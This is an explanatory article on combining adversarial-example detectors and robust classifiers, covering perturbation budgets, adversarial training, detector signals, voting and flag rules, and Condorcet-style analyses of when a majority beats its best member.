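# Ensembles of attack detectors and robust classifiers: voting rules, independent errors and accuracy under varied attacks

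## Attacks, detectors and robust classifiers

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. An attacker can often make it give a wrong answer by changing the input slightly, and researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Defenders use two kinds of model against these attacks. A robust classifier is trained or built to give the right class even when an input has been manipulated. An attack detector flags inputs that look manipulated and does not need to identify their right class.

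Some defences combine attack detectors and robust classifiers in an ensemble, which is a set of models, called members, plus a rule that turns their outputs into a single one. An ensemble with at least one attack detector and at least one robust classifier is a mixed ensemble. Whether it does better than its best member depends on how good the members are, whether they go wrong on the same inputs, and what the attacker is aiming at.

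### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat "cat", and an attacker then raises some of its numbers and lowers others, none by more than 8. A person still sees a cat, perhaps a slightly grainy one. If the classifier now outputs "frog", the altered picture is an adversarial example.

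Text can be attacked in the same way. Suppose a filter blocks the message "Verify your password today" as fraud. The attacker replaces the Latin letter "a" in "password" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. The reader sees no change, but the software receives a different string of characters. The attack succeeds if the filter lets the message through.

Both cases need a limit on the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Without one, the attacker could paste in a photograph of a real frog, and "frog" would be the right answer. For images, researchers usually cap the largest change to any single colour value, known as the ℓ∞ norm. The usual budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes. Another choice is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, for which a common CIFAR-10 budget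 is 0.5 with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two budgets are not interchangeable, since changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. For text, a natural budget is the number of changed characters or words, but this is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence that would still be clear with a dozen misspellings.

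### What the attacker knows

Once the budget is fixed, an attack is a search. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, write it as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here x is the original input, y its right label, f the classifier and δ the change. The loss 𝓛 grows as the classifier's output gets further from the right label. The attacker looks for the allowed change that maximizes the loss, and how well the search works depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

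In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's internal weights. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random change within the budget. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which nudging each colour value raises the loss, then moves every value a small step that way and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. It repeats this process; Xie and colleagues used 100 iterations. In a black-box attack, the attacker gets only the model's outputs and has no gradient, so they have to send in many altered inputs and watch how the outputs change. An attacker who knows nothing of the defence can still train a substitute model, make adversarial examples against it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the real target.

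For an ensemble, this scale has to be applied to each member separately. In *Unity is strength* (2021), Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues tested attack detectors against four attacks that exploit the classifier and ignore the detectors. The attacker in these tests has full knowledge of the classifier and none of the detectors. These are fixed attacks, meaning that they are made without regard to the defence. Craighero and colleagues left adaptive attacks, which are designed against the whole defence, including the detectors, for later work. A detector's results against fixed attacks tell us little about how it would perform against an attacker who knows it is there.

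### Adversarial training

Most robust classifiers come out of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked inputs. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give the usual formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i'),\, y_i)$$

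For each training image, the inner maximum in the formula finds the version within the budget that gives the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the sum of these worst-case losses. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues approximated it with ten PGD steps of 2/255 on each training image, within a budget of 8/255.

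The natural score for the result is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that get the right label. The main public leaderboard for it was introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021). It scores models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs only the model's outputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's entries in July 2026. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 75.28% of attacked images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 93.6% of clean (unmanipulated) images. The average robust accuracy across all 98 models was 53.44%. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet was 62.12%, at the smaller budget of 4/255.

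The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the table is not missing a large improvement since then. Their best CIFAR-10 model, from February 2026, reaches 72.03% robust and 95.13% clean accuracy, which makes it slightly less robust than the leader and slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Much of the progress in robust accuracy has come from training on extra images produced by a generative model. In their comparison, one network's robust accuracy rose from 63.96% with a million synthetic images to 67.31% with 20 million and three times as many training passes. The leaderboard's top entry uses a different method, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues describe in *MeanSparse* (2024). This add-on takes an already adversarially trained network and suppresses small fluctuations of its internal values around their average.

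Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended models of the same or a similar design and found the robust ones 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. This is one reason a defence that loses less accuracy and can work alongside an existing classifier is attractive.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. When Xie and colleagues tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models in 2024, a system that mixes classifiers came first under plain PGD, with 74.96%. Its accuracy fell to 68.06% under AutoAttack, which put it in third place, and to 67.07% under a sequence of 17 attacks. That is a total drop of nearly eight points, compared with between two and a little over three for the other nine models. One case does not show that combined systems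 generally behave this way, but it is a reason to ask which attack was used to obtain any figure for an ensemble.

### What detectors measure

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Designers have built this score from several kinds of signals.

One is unusual internal features. A deep network works in layers, each turning the numbers from the layer before (the features) into new ones, and an adversarial example may produce features that ordinary inputs seldom do. Craighero and colleagues combined three ways of measuring this:

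- Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the features lie from the centre of a class, in units of the usual spread.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates from the distances to an input's nearest neighbours how many directions the data around it spread out in.
- A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the features of ordinary inputs and scores a new input by its position relative to that boundary.

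The methods were compared on the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, which would be 50% with guessing. Against a simple one-step attack on one CIFAR-10 network, this figure was above 98% for every method. Against the more careful Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, the figures were 87%, 81% and 90%, in the order of the list.

These scores depend a good deal on which attack the designers used to tune the detector. On CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of the benchmark, local intrinsic dimensionality scored 98% against a multi-step attack when tuned on that attack, but 31%, well below chance, when tuned on the one-step attack. The same change in tuning lowered the score for Mahalanobis distance only from 99% to 98%.

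Inconsistency between layers is a related signal. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from the idea that an attack disturbs most layers only slightly but causes a sudden jump at a few. They train small helper networks, on clean data only, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last one. On a clean input the reconstruction errors are similar across layers, and a large error concentrated in one or two layers raises the detector's score. To test the idea, they compared images with altered copies over twelve combinations of dataset and model. At least one layer amplified the change beyond the normal range for 88% of attacked copies and 4% of harmlessly transformed ones. This test requires the clean original, which a working detector never has, so the detector needs the helper networks and the 88% is not its detection rate.

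A third approach is to transform the input and check whether the classifier's output changes. Slightly blurring a photograph of a cat should not change its label, but an adversarial example is often close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change can alter the label. The detector of Yun and colleagues refines this approach by learning a few transformations that keep the output stable on clean images. It then measures how much the output changes on a new image relative to how much the internal features change.

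The last signal is disagreement between models. If an adversarial example made against one classifier does not transfer, a second classifier will probably label it differently, and the input can be flagged. The signal fails when an example transfers well, because the models then all give the same wrong label. Models also disagree on clean images that are blurry or odd, which causes false alarms.

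A detector needs a threshold whatever signal it uses, and Yun and colleagues set it from clean data alone. The designer picks a tolerable false alarm rate, say 5%, and scores a fresh batch of clean inputs. With 100 inputs, their formula puts the threshold at the 96th lowest score. The designer finds out afterwards how many attacks score above it.

### Two hundred inputs, several scores

An invented example helps distinguish the measures. A robust classifier labels 100 clean images and an attacked version of each. It labels 93 of the clean images and 70 of the attacked ones correctly, which is not far from the current state of the art. Adding a detector in front of the classifier lets the system reject images. If the detector flags an image, the system treats it as suspicious and gives no label. Otherwise, the system uses the classifier's label.

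Say the detector flags 5 of the clean images, all of which the classifier would have labelled correctly. It also flags 60 of the attacked images, of which the classifier would have labelled 42 correctly and 18 wrongly. The other 40 attacked images reach the classifier, which labels 28 correctly and 12 wrongly.

| Measure | Definition | Classifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | share of clean inputs that get the right label; a rejection counts as an error | 93% | 88% |
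| False-alarm rate | share of clean inputs that the detector flags | – | 5% |
| Detection rate | share of attacked inputs that the detector flags | – | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | share of attacked inputs that get the right label | 70% | 28% |
| System robust accuracy | share of attacked inputs that get the right label or a rejection | 70% | 88% |
| Attack success rate, if the aim is to get a wrong label accepted | share of attempts that achieve the aim | 30% | 12% |
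| Attack success rate, if the aim is to prevent a right label | share of attempts that achieve the aim | 30% | 72% |

Adding the detector raises the score from 70% to 88% if a rejection counts as success, and lowers it to 28% if it doesn't. A third way to score the same system is to count only the attacked images it accepts. The classifier gets 28 of those 40 right, which is 70%, the same score as without the detector.

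Whether a rejection should count as a success depends on what happens after it. A mail filter that quarantines a malicious attachment has done its job, even if it doesn't identify the malware family. A car that rejects an image of a stop sign still has to do something at the junction. An attacker who only wants to take a service down would be satisfied with 60 rejections in 100.

System robust accuracy also has a loophole, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) closes it with a stricter definition. A system is robust on an image only if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within the budget. A system that rejects everything then scores zero. In the example, the system mislabels or rejects 12 of the clean images. Its score under Tramèr's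 definition would therefore be between 76% and 88%, depending on how many of those 12 images it also fails on when they are attacked, and lower still if some other change within the budget defeats it. Anyone who uses the looser measure should at least report clean accuracy with it.

When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber detected attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that catches 60% of attacks and flags about 5% of clean inputs raises about 500 false alarms for every 6 attacks it catches.

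### How much a detector could add

Tramèr proved that detecting an attack is, for the most part, not much easier than classifying the attacked input correctly, so adding a detector is unlikely to be an easy way to a large gain. If a system with a detector is robust, in his strict sense, up to a distance ε, then one can build from it an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is equally robust up to ε/2.

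The construction takes an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from its original. If the system accepts the image, the construction uses the system's label. If the system rejects it, the construction searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original, which the system accepts, is within that distance. The label is correct because every image within ε/2 of the attacked image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and in that region the system gives either the right label or none.

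Nobody can run this search on a real neural network in reasonable time, but it still helps us judge whether a detection claim is plausible. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr points out that researchers know of no way to gain robustness through extra computation of this kind. A detection claim at 8/255 should therefore surprise us about as much as a classification claim at 4/255. He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.

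Tramèr concludes that the option to reject inputs helps little if at all. On the usual benchmark, though, halving the perturbation budget does make some difference to accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model of Huang and colleagues scores 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255, so its score at 4/255 must lie between the two. By Tramèr's equivalence, a good system with a detector might reach roughly that score at 8/255. This leaves some room for improvement, but a claim of 95% or more at 8/255 would need extraordinary evidence.

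### Independent errors, and why combine at all

The case for a mixed ensemble is that each kind of member can handle attacked images that the other gets wrong. In the example, the classifier alone mislabels 30 attacked images, and the detector stops 18 of them. The detector alone lets 40 through without labeling them, and the classifier labels 28 of those correctly. Yun and colleagues count it as an advantage of detectors that a developer can add one to an adversarially trained classifier without retraining anything.

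How well the members make up for each other's errors depends on which inputs each gets wrong. Two members make independent errors if an error by one on an input makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. The errors in the example are independent because the detector misses 40% of the images that the classifier labels correctly (28 of 70) and 40% of those it mislabels (12 of 30). The share of images that both get wrong is therefore the product of their error rates, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

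Even with both error rates fixed, system robust accuracy depends on how much the two members' errors overlap, so it can't be calculated from their individual scores. If the detector's 40 misses include all 30 of the images that the classifier mislabels, all 30 get through with the wrong label. System robust accuracy is then 70%, the same as without the detector, and the detector only rejects images that the classifier labels correctly. If the misses all fall on images that the classifier labels correctly, no wrong label gets through and system robust accuracy is 100%.

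There is some evidence that ensemble members differ in which attacked images they catch. Craighero and colleagues counted the attacked images that each of their detectors found. Most were caught by both detectors in a pair, but a substantial number were caught by only one. This difference is encouraging, but it is weaker than independence, and it was measured between two detectors rather than between a detector and a robust classifier.

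It also comes from fixed attacks. An attacker who knows both members will search for inputs that defeat both, and so can create the overlap that the designer hoped to avoid. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used adaptive attacks to reduce one ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

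## Rules that turn votes and flags into one output

An ensemble's accuracy depends on both its members and how it combines their outputs. The most familiar method is to follow the majority, but "majority" is ambiguous in a mixed ensemble because the members vote on different questions. Detectors vote on whether an image is suspicious, without supporting any particular label, while classifiers vote for a label, such as "stop" for a traffic sign, without judging whether anyone has tampered with the image.

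A car's sign reader might have two detectors and three classifiers. Suppose it receives a picture of a stop sign that an attacker has altered. Detector 1 flags the picture and detector 2 does not. Two classifiers label it "stop" and the third labels it "yield". "Stop" wins two to one among the classifiers, but its two votes are not a majority of all five members. The detectors alone are tied, but if every member that doesn't flag the picture counts as a vote to accept it, four of the five accept it.

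"Voting" among the classifiers is also ambiguous. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) distinguishes majority voting, in which a label needs more than half of the votes, from plurality voting, in which it only needs more votes than any other label. If five classifiers split 2–1–1–1, the leading label has a plurality but no majority. With three classifiers, the two rules always give the same result, because a label needs at least two votes to lead outright.

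### Votes on labels and averaged scores

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, write the majority rule for T classifiers as

$$H(x) = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{T} h_{ik}(x) > T/2 \\ \text{no output} & \text{if no label meets this condition} \end{cases}$$

Here h_ik(x) is 1 if classifier i gives input x the label c_k, and 0 otherwise. The plurality rule has no threshold and outputs the label with the largest sum. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) uses plurality voting to protect models that classify program code, but the votes come from a single model that labels many slightly altered copies of the same input.

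Both rules ignore how confident each classifier is. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label, and the alternative, often called soft voting, adds these up:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_{c_j} \sum_{i=1}^{T} g_{ij}(x)$$

Here g_ij(x) is the probability that classifier i gives to label c_j. Averaging the probabilities gives the same winner as adding them.

Suppose the three classifiers in the example give "stop" probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and give "yield" the remaining probability. "Stop" wins the vote two to one and also has the higher total probability, 1.90 to 1.10. If a stronger attack lowers the second classifier's probability for "stop" from 0.60 to 0.45, "yield" wins the vote, but "stop" still has the higher total, 1.75 to 1.25.

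Averaging can also pick the wrong label when voting picks the right one. Suppose the correct label is "stop" and three classifiers give it probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The vote goes to "stop", but the totals favour "yield" by 1.85 to 1.15, because one classifier's high confidence in the wrong label outweighs the other two's slight preference for the right one. Gao and colleagues warn that a high probability doesn't always mean that a classifier is correct, and there is even less reason to trust it on attacked inputs.

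### Six ways to combine the members

Designers of mixed ensembles can choose from these rules:

- **Any flag:** if at least one detector flags the input, reject it.
- **Majority of flags:** if more than half of the detectors flag the input, reject it.
- **All flags:** reject the input only if every detector flags it.
- **"Suspicious" as a class:** count each flag as a vote for an extra label, "suspicious", and each classifier's output as a vote for its label. A detector that doesn't flag the input casts no vote. Output the label with the most votes, or reject the input if "suspicious" wins.
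- **Filter, then vote:** run the detectors and apply one of the flag rules above. If the input passes, let the classifiers vote and output the winning label.
- **Classifier disagreement:** if all the classifiers give the same label, output it. If they don't, reject the input.

The three flag rules differ only in m, the number of flags needed for a rejection. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses three malware detectors and calls m = 1 the minority rule, m = 2 the majority rule and m = 3 the consensus rule.

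Designers can also apply these rules to scores. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) gives each detector a score that is positive when the detector flags the input, and implements the any-flag rule by taking the highest of three scores. By the same logic, the majority rule for three detectors takes the middle score and the all-flags rule takes the lowest. Instead of voting, Craighero and colleagues used logistic regression to learn how much weight to give each score.

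Flag rules decide only whether to reject an input, so a system that also needs a label must then take a vote among the classifiers. *GAT* (2019) reverses this order. Its classifier first proposes a label, and a detector for that label then checks the input. The system rejects the input if the detector's score is below a threshold.

Treating "suspicious" as a class lets the classifiers outvote the detectors. If an attack makes all three classifiers in the example output "yield", that label wins three to two even when both detectors flag the picture. The detectors are then overruled when the system most needs them, and adding classifiers makes the problem worse. *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) also adds a reject class, but assigns it whenever the system's confidence falls below a threshold. The reject class therefore doesn't have to win a vote,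 though a higher threshold rejects more clean inputs as well as more attacked ones.

### Using disagreement as a detector

The classifier-disagreement rule needs no separate detector. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, call it unanimity and compare it with majority voting and averaging. They show that unanimity is at least as hard to fool as averaging. To defeat unanimity, an attacker has to make every classifier score the same wrong label above the right one. That label's average score is then also higher than the right label's, so any attack that gets a wrong label past unanimity also defeats averaging.

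Requiring unanimity also leads to more rejections of clean inputs. In Jonas and Evans's tests on handwritten digits, a single robust classifier mislabelled 5.0% of clean images. Two classifiers under the unanimity rule mislabelled 1.3% and rejected another 5.0%, while ten mislabelled only 0.1% but rejected 9.7%. Clean accuracy therefore falls from 95.0% with one classifier to 93.7% with two and 90.2% with ten. For harder tasks, Jonas and Evans suggest letting a few members disagree or treating closely related labels as the same.

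*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart, 2017) measures how much the classifiers disagree. Each classifier ranks the labels from most to least likely, starting at 0. The system adds up each label's ranks and uses the lowest total as its disagreement score, which is zero when all the classifiers have the same first choice. In the sign example, if every classifier has "stop" and "yield" as its top two, "stop" gets 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and "yield" gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the disagreement score is 1. The system rejects inputs whose score is above a threshold.

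The system labels the inputs it accepts by adding probabilities, because this worked better than using the ranks. A designer can therefore use one rule to decide whether to trust an input and another to label it.

Bagnall and colleagues' five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble rejected 4.6% of clean images but 39.2% of images with harmless random noise. The higher rate is partly intentional, since they had trained the members to disagree on noisy images.

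### One picture under every rule

The table shows the result of each rule on the sign example, first as given and then with one classifier's label changed from "stop" to "yield". The right label is "stop" in both cases. If a picture passes a flag rule, the classifiers vote on its label. Averaging uses the probabilities given earlier and ignores the detectors.

| Rule | Labels "stop", "stop", "yield" | Labels "stop", "yield", "yield" |
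|---|---|---|
| Any flag, then vote | reject | reject |
| Majority of flags, then vote | "stop" | "yield" (wrong) |
| All flags, then vote | "stop" | "yield" (wrong) |
| "Suspicious" as a class, plurality | "stop", with 2 votes against 1 and 1 | "yield" (wrong), with 2 votes against 1 and 1 |
| "Suspicious" as a class, majority of all five members | reject, since no label has 3 votes | reject, since no label has 3 votes |
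| Classifier disagreement | reject | reject |
| Averaged probabilities | "stop" | "stop" |

The three vote-counting rules that avoid the error in the second case do so by rejecting the picture. They also reject it in the first case, where the majority of classifiers is right. If the same outputs came from a clean picture, those rejections would count as errors.

No rule that only counts votes could output "stop" in the first case and avoid "yield" in the second, because both cases have one flag, two votes for one label and one for the other. Averaging succeeds here because it uses the classifiers' confidence, but it would fail with less favourable probabilities. A system could also give more weight to classifiers that have been more accurate in the past, or require stronger evidence for labels that would be dangerous if wrong.

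### Missed attacks and false alarms with three detectors

The choice among the flag rules is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that each of three detectors flags 70% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones, and that their errors are independent on both kinds of input. If p is the chance that one detector flags an input, the chance that at least m of the three do is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ flags}) = \sum_{k=m}^{3} \binom{3}{k} p^k (1-p)^{3-k}$$

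Setting p to 0.70 gives the system's detection rate, and setting it to 0.05 gives its false-alarm rate.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.700 | 0.050 |
| Any | 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 | 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143 |
| Majority | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784 | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007 |
| All | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.05³ = 0.0001 |

The "any" rule misses 27 attacks in 1,000 but raises nearly three times as many false alarms as a single detector. The "all" rule almost eliminates false alarms but misses about two thirds of the attacks. The majority rule misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector, because each detector is right more than half the time on both attacked and clean inputs.

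The best rule depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks. The majority rule catches about 78 of them and raises about 720 false alarms, while the "any" rule catches about 97 and raises about 14,250. Switching from majority to "any" adds roughly 715 false alarms for each additional attack caught. That might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a quick automatic check, but probably not if a person has to review each one.

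Designers can also adjust the detectors' thresholds to suit the rule. To keep the system's false-alarm rate at 5%, each detector can flag about 1.7% of clean inputs under "any", 13.5% under majority and 37% under "all". The stricter thresholds under "any" would lower each detector's detection rate, and the looser ones under the other two rules would raise it. The table compares the rules at the same thresholds, so it exaggerates the differences between them.

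All of these figures assume independent errors. If the three detectors always flagged the same inputs, every rule would give 0.70 and 0.05, and the second and third detectors would add nothing. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the idealized benefit depends entirely on independent faults, and that programmers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. It also cites later work that found several versions can still be useful without full independence. The same could be true of detectors, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain would remain.

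MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.detectors.ensemble_detector*, part of a security library from Huawei, lets developers combine any number of detectors under a policy of "vote", "all" or "any". The default, "vote", flags an input when more than half of the detectors do.

### Ties and abstentions

Requiring more than half of the detectors to flag an input differs from requiring at least half only when the number of detectors is even. With two detectors and one flag, MindSpore's "vote" policy lets the input through, so it behaves like "all". If the code required at least half, it would behave like "any". For two independent detectors with the rates used above, this change would raise the detection rate from 0.49 to 0.91 and the false-alarm rate from 0.0025 to 0.0975.

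Ties among classifiers leave the system without a label. The simplest response is to reject the input, but Gao and colleagues list a missing output as a hazard in itself. They suggest that when all three classifiers disagree, the system should use the label from the one with the best record. In their experiments, however, they defaulted to AlexNet, which was the least accurate of the three on clean images.

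On traffic signs attacked with PGD at a budget of 0.03, majority voting and added probabilities were almost equally accurate, at 61.74% and 61.85%. But majority voting made 338 errors of the most dangerous kind, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80, compared with 66 for added probabilities and 539 for AlexNet alone. The default is a plausible cause of much of the difference between the two rules, though Gao and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

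Wei and Liu's system flags an input when its members agree too little, and uses confidence to choose between labels with nearly equal support. In one of their illustrations, three classifiers label an attacked picture of a horse "horse", "frog" and "deer", and the system flags it. Under a different attack, the same three output "cat", "horse" and "cat". The system accepts "cat" because two members made the same mistake, and a tie rule does not protect against that.

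A narrow lead can be almost as unreliable as a tie. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (Liang and Samavi, 2020) uses a statistical test to check whether the leading label is far enough ahead of the second. The test calculates how likely a lead of at least that size would be if each vote were a fair coin toss between the two labels. If chance could easily explain the lead, the system abstains or issues a warning.

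The ensembles had 50 networks. If all 50 votes went to two labels, an ensemble using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level would return the majority label at a split of 33 to 17 but abstain at 32 to 18. The method doesn't suit small ensembles. With five members, the system would always abstain at this level, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.25% chance of arising from coin tosses.

Individual members can abstain too, for example when a malware detector can't read a file. The designer must then decide whether a majority means more than half of all members or more than half of those that voted. If two of five classifiers output "stop", one outputs "yield" and two abstain, "stop" has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members. Counting all members is more cautious but leads to more rejections when members abstain.

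## When a majority beats its best member

With three equally good detectors and independent errors, a majority missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms than any detector alone. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general rule behind this result in 1785, for juries. His theorem concerns n voters who choose between two answers, one of them right. It assumes that n is odd, that every voter is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

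$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If p is above one half, this probability rises with each added pair of voters and approaches 1. In a mixed ensemble, the theorem applies separately to the detectors' flags and to the classifiers' labels.

### How an attack reverses the theorem

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the result by adding two voters at a time. The newcomers matter only when a single vote separates the two answers. If the wrong answer leads by one vote, they overturn it when both are right. If the right answer leads by one, they overturn it when both are wrong. With n = 2m + 1 voters to begin with, the net change is

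$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{2m+1}{m}\, [p(1-p)]^{m+1}\, (2p-1)$$

Every factor except the last is positive, so an added pair helps if p is above one half and hurts if it is below.

| Accuracy of each member | 1 member | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

As the number of members grows without limit, the vote's accuracy approaches 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (2019) also derives this result.

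Both rows can describe the same ensemble. Suppose three classifiers each label 80% of clean images correctly but only 40% of attacked ones. A majority vote raises accuracy by almost ten points on the clean images but lowers it by almost five on the attacked ones, so a developer who tested only on clean images would miss the drop.

Many robust classifiers are only slightly above the 50% turning point. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel reviewed average 53.44% accuracy under attack, and a majority vote of three models with that accuracy and independent errors would reach only 55.2%.

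The accuracy above which voting helps can be lower when there are more than two labels, because a plurality can be right with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. If five classifiers are each right 40% of the time and no two wrong votes agree, two right votes are enough to win, and the plurality is right 66.3% of the time. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports that different models are not very likely to give an adversarial example the same wrong label, so an ensemble could realistically get some of this benefit. An attacker who pushes every member towards one chosen label would remove it, although the paper notes that such targeted attacks transfer less well between models.

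Detectors cast yes-or-no votes and don't have this advantage. In *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, Zhu (2013) derives a minimum requirement for large ensembles when the two classes are equally common. For detectors, this means the detection rates must average at least 50% and the false-alarm rates at most 50%.

A majority vote can do worse than its members even when each one beats random guessing. A detector that flags 30% of attacked inputs and 2% of clean ones is right on 64% of a test set with equal numbers of each. A majority of three such detectors with independent errors flags only 21.6% of the attacks, and a larger majority flags even fewer. Flagging an input whenever any detector flags it, or using looser thresholds, would make better use of these detectors.

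### Unequal members

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that all voters are equally accurate, so a majority that beats one voter also beats the best. The members of a real ensemble differ in accuracy, and a developer who has found the best one can use it alone instead of taking a vote.

Suppose the best of three members has accuracy a and the other two have accuracy b. The majority differs from the best member only when the other two agree against it. They correct the best member when it is wrong and they are both right, and they wrongly overrule it when it is right and they are both wrong. With independent errors, the majority therefore beats the best member if

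$$(1-a)\,b^2 > a\,(1-b)^2$$

Dividing both sides by (1 − a)(1 − b)² gives

$$\frac{a}{1-a} < \left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^2$$

The ratio a/(1 − a) is the odds that the best member is right. If its accuracy is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, so the other two members each need odds better than 3 to 1, which means an accuracy above 75%. If their accuracy is 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, almost eleven points below the best member. If their accuracy is 80%, the majority is right 92.8% of the time.

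| Accuracy of the best member | Accuracy that each of the other two must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 55.1% |
| 70% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 99% | 90.9% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard labels 75.28% of attacked images correctly. For a three-model majority vote to beat it, its two partners would each need to label more than 63.6% correctly, even if the models' errors were independent. With two partners of average robustness, the majority would be right about 66% of the time under the same assumption.

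Adding more weak members fixes this slowly. When the member with 90% accuracy is joined by four members with 60% accuracy instead of two, the majority's accuracy falls slightly further, to 78.6%. A majority vote would need around 40 independent members with 60% accuracy to match a single member with 90%.

### Weighting votes by their log-odds

If errors are independent and the developer knows each member's accuracy, a weighted vote can do at least as well as the best member. Shteingart and colleagues show that an equal vote makes the fewest errors when all members are equally accurate, and their argument extends to members of unequal accuracy.

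Let each vote y be +1 or −1. If the true answer is +1, member i votes +1 with probability p_i and −1 with probability 1 − p_i. If the true answer is −1, these probabilities swap. Independence lets us multiply the members' probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{votes} \mid +1)}{P(\text{votes} \mid -1)} = \sum_i y_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

When both answers are equally common, the best choice is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each member's best weight is therefore the logarithm of its odds of being correct. The weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 90%, 1.39 for 80% and 0.41 for 60%. A member with an accuracy of 50% has a weight of zero, and a less accurate member has a negative weight because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

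Two 60% members have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can't outvote the 90% member, and the weighted vote stays at 90% accuracy. Two 80% members have a combined weight of 2.77 and can outvote it, so accuracy is again 92.8%. It would take six 60% members, all in agreement, to outvote the 90% member.

Weighting votes also lets weak members help without doing harm. With accuracies of 90%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 60%, an equal vote is right 89.6% of the time, less than the best member alone. The weighted vote is right 93.1% of the time, slightly more than a vote among only the best three.

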